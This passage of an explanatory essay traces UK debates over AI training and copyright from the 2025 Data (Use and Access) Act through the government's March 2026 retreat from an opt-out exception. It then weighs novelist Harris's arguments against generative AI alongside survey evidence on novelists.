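The Commons then rejected the transparency amendment by invoking financial privilege, a rule that gives MPs the final say on public spending. Ministers said there was no budget for new regulations, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms 'ping pong' continues*. After another exchange between the two Houses in May, Kidron proposed Amendment 49F, which would have required the government, rather than any company, to state its view of the scale of copyright infringement by AI developers and publish a draft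 bill on transparency. UK Parliament's official record shows that the Lords passed it on 2 June by 242 votes to 116.

The objection about spending was much weaker against this version, since a statement and a draft bill cost little. Ministers could still say that it committed them to legislation before they had decided on a policy. The Commons rejected the amendment the next day by 317 votes to 185, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025).

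On 4 June Kidron asked the Lords to insist on their amendment. The minister warned them about "double insistence", when both Houses insist on their positions over the same amendment and the whole bill can fall. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the minister says that this would destroy a bill that "does nothing to weaken copyright law", along with new offences for intimate deepfakes and help for bereaved parents who need their children's data. Kidron answered that obstructing creators who wanted to identify the people taking their work was "aiding and abetting", not neutral.

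The novelist and Conservative peer Lord Dobbs said in the same debate that the government's vote had shrunk in every round, and compared the decline to Napoleon's retreat from Moscow (Parallel Parliament). But the government's vote had fallen only from 125 to 116, and Kidron's had fallen by 30 between 12 May and 2 June. Peers still clearly supported her, but they could not force the Commons to agree.

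### What the Act required

The Commons refused again on 10 June and offered changes of its own. The two Houses agreed on the text the next day, as Hogan Lovells reported, and the bill became law on 19 June 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act does not make developers disclose anything about their training data. It gives the government three tasks, which the UK Government has set out by section:

- Section 135 requires an assessment of the economic impact of the options in the consultation. Northridge Law notes that it must consider copyright owners, AI developers and the people who use AI systems.
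- Section 136 requires a report on the use of copyright works to develop AI. It must cover technical means of controlling access to works, the effect of copyright on developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement.
- Section 137 requires a statement to Parliament on the progress of both documents within six months.

In July, Mosse called the bill "theft-legitimising" and wrote that the battle "has been lost". The campaigners had lost on transparency, but the Act did not change the law on copying. It also required ministers to produce the economic study whose absence Mosse had complained about, and to publish it with the report on copyright by 18 March 2026.

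## The government's retreat and Harris's later position

After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law, the technology and culture secretaries brought creative and AI firms together in July and September 2025. Officials then set up expert groups on technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creators. The groups first met in late November and early December. Later in December the government published a progress statement with the first results of the consultation.

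### What the consultation measured

The government had received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through its online survey and the rest by email. About eighty officials read them all without using AI. According to the UK Government, 88% of those who used the online survey chose option 1, which would require a licence in every case, and 7% wanted no change to the law. Only 3% chose option 3, which ministers had preferred, and 0.5% chose a broad exception with no opt-out.

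In March 2026 the UK government published new percentages that also counted preferences sent by email. Support for option 1 fell to 81%, support for no change rose to 10%, and support for option 3 stayed at 3%. The two sets of figures imply that only about three in ten of the emails asked for option 1, and about the same share asked for no change. In both sets, more than nine in ten respondents chose an option with no new exception.

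None of these figures measures public opinion, because respondents chose to take part rather than being selected to resemble the population, and those with most to lose had most reason to reply. More replies from the same groups would not have corrected this bias. Over 3,000 responses followed templates that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each one separately. The government acknowledged that creators had replied in large numbers and that the AI users who replied might not represent all the sectors where people use AI.

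The results are more useful for judging option 3 as a compromise. Creators rejected it, and technology-sector respondents, whom it was meant to help, were split between it and the broad exception.

### Ministers change their minds

Ian Murray, a minister in the technology department, told MPs on 7 January 2026 that the priority was to "get this right - not legislate prematurely", as Parallel Parliament records. Six days later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The transcript is in *AI and copyright* (2026).

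The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, asked Kendall and Nandy whether they would rule out a broad exception, as Australia had done. Neither would, though Kendall described "a genuine reset moment". Nandy said of the consultation that "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model", and Kendall agreed that this had probably been the wrong approach. Nandy also said that the opt-out itself raised problems ministers had not fully understood and did not yet know how to solve. She said these problems might be solved, but there was no workable proposal for now.

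Oliver Ilott, the senior official responsible for AI, explained two of the problems. When a blogger quotes a paragraph from a novel in a review, nothing in the web page marks the paragraph as the novelist's, so a developer's software cannot tell that the novelist's opt-out applies to it. The other problem, which large developers had raised in the consultation, was that owners would withdraw too much work if opting out became easy.

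This second problem is probably less severe for ordinary web pages, whose owners may not care enough to refuse, but it is severe for novels. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 93% of the 258 published novelists surveyed said they would probably or definitely opt out. Some would no doubt have given up because of the paperwork, but then the exception would have depended on authors failing to opt out when they wanted to.

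Authors kept up the pressure as the 18 March deadline approached. On 10 March the Society of Authors announced that thousands of authors had published an empty book, *Don't Steal This Book*, in protest at AI companies' use of their work. A day later it announced Human Authored, a label for books written by people. Ganley (2026), in *CEO Blog*, links to both announcements. The label helps readers choose between finished books but does not address AI training, which the opt-out concerned. The empty book was aimed at training, but it can hardly have caused the government's retreat, because ministers had backed away from option 3 two months earlier. Harris no longer chaired the Society, and its campaigns do not establish her own position.

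### The March 2026 report

The government announced on 18 March that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in AI and in other countries' laws. The Society called this a "hard-won moment" and said the government had scrapped the exception. This slightly overstated the decision, because ministers had withdrawn their preference for the exception but had not ruled it out.

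They did not adopt the respondents' favourite either. The government still feared that option 1 would keep some models out of Britain, and decided not to change the law on foreign training for the time being. It also declined to pursue the broad exception. In the four areas where creators had asked for practical help, it proposed the following:

- On transparency, it would work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, and keep watching the rules in other countries.
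- On technical standards, it would encourage tools that the market develops and keep the need for regulation under review.
- On licensing, it would stay out of the market for now, while looking at ways to open up valuable datasets, including through a planned Creative Content Exchange.
- On enforcement, it would look for barriers that stop owners asserting their rights, and consider a regulator's role if Parliament ever legislated on transparency.

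This was less than Nandy had suggested in January, when she told peers that the expert groups saw a need for transparent processes "underpinned by legislation", and that only government could introduce such requirements. By March, the government was saying only that best practice might later inform legislation. Yet over 90% of respondents had agreed that developers should disclose their sources, and technology companies also accepted the principle. Respondents disagreed about how detailed the disclosure should be. Creative bodies wanted to be able to identify individual works, while developers large and small said that this would be expensive and hard to do accurately. As a compromise, some respondents suggested that developers publish a list of datasets and give owners details of particular works on request.

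Foreign rules will give British novelists only limited help. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model there, and since August 2025 it has required a public summary of training data. The official template requires the main public datasets and the web crawlers used, but not a list of works. A developer might therefore have to name a dataset like Books3 but not the books in it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary".

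The government was more interested in a narrower exception for scientific research or for public purposes such as detecting harmful content online. This exception could exclude pirated copies and models that generate work that competes with the originals. A company could not then use it to train a general-purpose chatbot, and this restriction would remove most of the novelists' objection. However, ministers had not defined the exception's limits, and a research model can later become a commercial product.

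Another possibility was the system India proposed in December 2025, under which developers could use any work they had lawfully accessed but would have to pay for it. This would address the complaint about payment, but creators would lose the right to refuse. Kendall told peers that many creators disliked this option most.

The government's only firm proposal to change copyright law was to end protection for works that a computer generates without a human author, which British law has protected since 1988. Work that a person makes with AI's help would remain protected. A publisher could then no longer claim copyright of this kind in the text of a novel written entirely by a machine.

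### What the economic evidence could show

The UK government's *Copyright and AI Impact Assessment* (2026) put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and named no preferred option, on the grounds that the evidence was changing too fast. It therefore did not include the estimate of creators' losses that Kate Mosse had wanted.

It did set out the likely direction of each effect. The government expected that under existing law, licensing would grow but copyright would keep limiting the training of large models in Britain. With compulsory licensing, creators might earn more, but the country might lose access to some models. A broad exception would benefit AI firms most but might discourage investment in creative work. The effect of option 3 depended on how many owners opted out and whether developers then bought licences.

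The large figures in the assessment are easy to misuse. It estimates, based on OECD work, that AI adoption could add the equivalent of £55–140 billion to the British economy in 2030. That is the possible gain from all uses of AI, and nobody had worked out how much of it a change in copyright law would bring or prevent. The creative industries contributed £146 billion in 2024, but £62 billion of that came from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Comparing the creative industries with the AI sector, which contributed about £12 billion, therefore counts some of the same companies on both sides.

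The government's decision not to legislate was reasonable, because it had no good economic case for option 3 and its opponents had no good estimate of the damage that option would do. The government commissioned research on how creative businesses deal with AI licensing, and said that any future bill would come with a full assessment.

### From March to December 2026

Kendall said alongside the report that "people should be paid fairly for the work that they do", according to the International Publishers Association's *Copyright update UK government statement on copyright and AI*. The Lords committee had also published a report that month, and ministers replied on 15 May. According to the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the reply confirmed that the government had no current plans to amend copyright law. Keeley welcomed the end of a preference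 for the opt-out, which she said would have been "unworkable" and unfair to individual rights holders, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they had used. It passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to respond. On 27 August the government said it was still considering such a duty as part of a review of how creators can control their work online, and that any requirement would have to be useful, workable and proportionate.

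By the autumn it was unclear who was in charge. After a reorganisation, the business and science department was answering the petition, while Murray, now minister for the creative industries, was in a different department. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask him which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, which is in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or face) that had been due that summer, and when the review of creators' control would appear. She wanted answers by 30 October.

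Australia, meanwhile, was reconsidering the position that Keeley had held up as an example. In October, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked plan for an opt-out there. The plan suggests that a government can return to a policy it has ruled out, and the British government had not ruled out an opt-out.

The law on training in December 2026 was therefore much the same as two years earlier. A company that copies novels in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, and no British statute requires it to disclose which books it used. Getty Images went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 to challenge the High Court's ruling on models trained abroad, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explained.

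### Harris's case against generative AI

Harris's fullest statement on AI is an undated essay on her website, *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI*. It starts with the reasons people make art. Harris writes that the earliest artists had no patrons or public, and wanted only to leave a mark and tell others that they had been there. She says generative AI takes artists' work, "often without the artist's consent", and turns it into something uniform, which she compares to a factory turning scraps of meat into sausages. The essay does not mention the opt-out, the government or copyright.

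If Harris licensed her novels to a developer for an agreed price, she could no longer complain that it had taken them without her consent. But consent takes up only one clause of the essay, and most of the rest would apply equally to a model trained entirely on licensed books. Such a model would still have no life experience to draw on and would still encourage people to think that art needs only the right commands. Companies could still use it in place of illustrators, translators and audiobook narrators.

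A licence might even make things worse from Harris's point of view, because she accepts that AI's output will improve if companies keep training it on "authentic human work". This fits her prediction in May 2025 that AI would decline as it trained on its own output, and it gives her a reason to refuse permission at any price. Neither option 3 nor the licensing that most respondents wanted would have satisfied her.

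Her complaint about diversity is harder to reconcile with her complaint about consent. She argues that AI erases voices from other cultures and classes because developers train it largely on the work of a privileged majority. If so, training it on a wider range of books would help, but requiring authors' consent might narrow that range. Harris could answer that AI imitation is no substitute for hearing those voices, but then the make-up of the training data would hardly matter.

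Harris also describes AI as "just a predictive algorithm" that picks the next most likely piece. This is roughly right for pre-training but leaves out the later training. For ChatGPT, people wrote model answers and ranked the system's attempts, and the developer used those rankings to train it further. Her main argument does not depend on how AI works. If the value of a novel lies in one person telling another what life has been like, a machine's novel lacks it however good the prose is. A reader who cares only about the effect of the words has no reason to accept this view of a novel's value, and better models will not settle the disagreement.

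Harris writes that the average professional author earns less than £7,000 a year. The University of Cambridge cites a median of £7,000 for 2022, from research on UK authors' earnings, so she is very nearly right if "average" means the median. Most of that year came before ChatGPT's release, so the figure shows that authors had little income to lose but does not measure what AI has cost them. Harris does not claim that it does, and says that poor pay for artists is nothing new.

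Harris's claim about the brain is much weaker. She writes that regular use of AI inhibits brain function "as much as alcohol abuse", especially in teenagers, but names no source. A study would have to compare heavy AI users with heavy drinkers on the same measure, and show a lasting effect rather than less effort during a single task, to support this. Without such a study, there is no good reason to accept the comparison.

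### Is it just a tool?

Harris anticipates the reply that AI is a tool like the printing press or the word processor. She argues that those inventions brought literacy and art to more people, while AI takes work away from creators and claims it as its own. Many novelists seem to hold a position between these views. Clementine Collett, who ran the Cambridge survey between February and May 2025, found that 33% of the novelists surveyed used AI in their writing process, mainly for tasks they did not consider creative. About 20% used it to look up facts and about 8% to edit text they had written without it.

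Some 97% of the novelists surveyed were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, and 87% were about it writing short sections. The survey supports the argument that AI is a useful tool for research and routine work, but it supports Harris on composition. It also suggests that a third of her colleagues were already using generative AI despite her call to reject it altogether, and the models have improved greatly since early 2025. Novelists who find AI useful can still object to how a company built it.

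The novelists largely shared her fears about work. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace them entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income, often by taking the copywriting or translation work that supported their fiction. These losses are self-reported, and other things may have contributed to them. Fifty-nine percent said they knew that developers had trained AI on their work, a figure to treat with more caution because most authors in the 2024 ALCS survey did not know either way. The Atlantic's LibGen search tool appeared while Collett's survey was running and may explain some of the difference, though a listing there did not prove that developers had used a book for training.

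Authors also disagree about whether any use of generative AI can be ethical. Davis (2026) reported in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* that the Society of Authors and writers' organisations in four other countries launched a charter on 14 October 2026 for the responsible use of AI by publishers, agents and prize bodies, with Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier among its backers. The next day Ganley apologised for failing to explain the charter's purpose and wrote that there "can never be any truly ethical use" of the technology, because of how developers had trained it and the harm it does. On 21 October the Society withdrew from the charter to listen to members' concerns.
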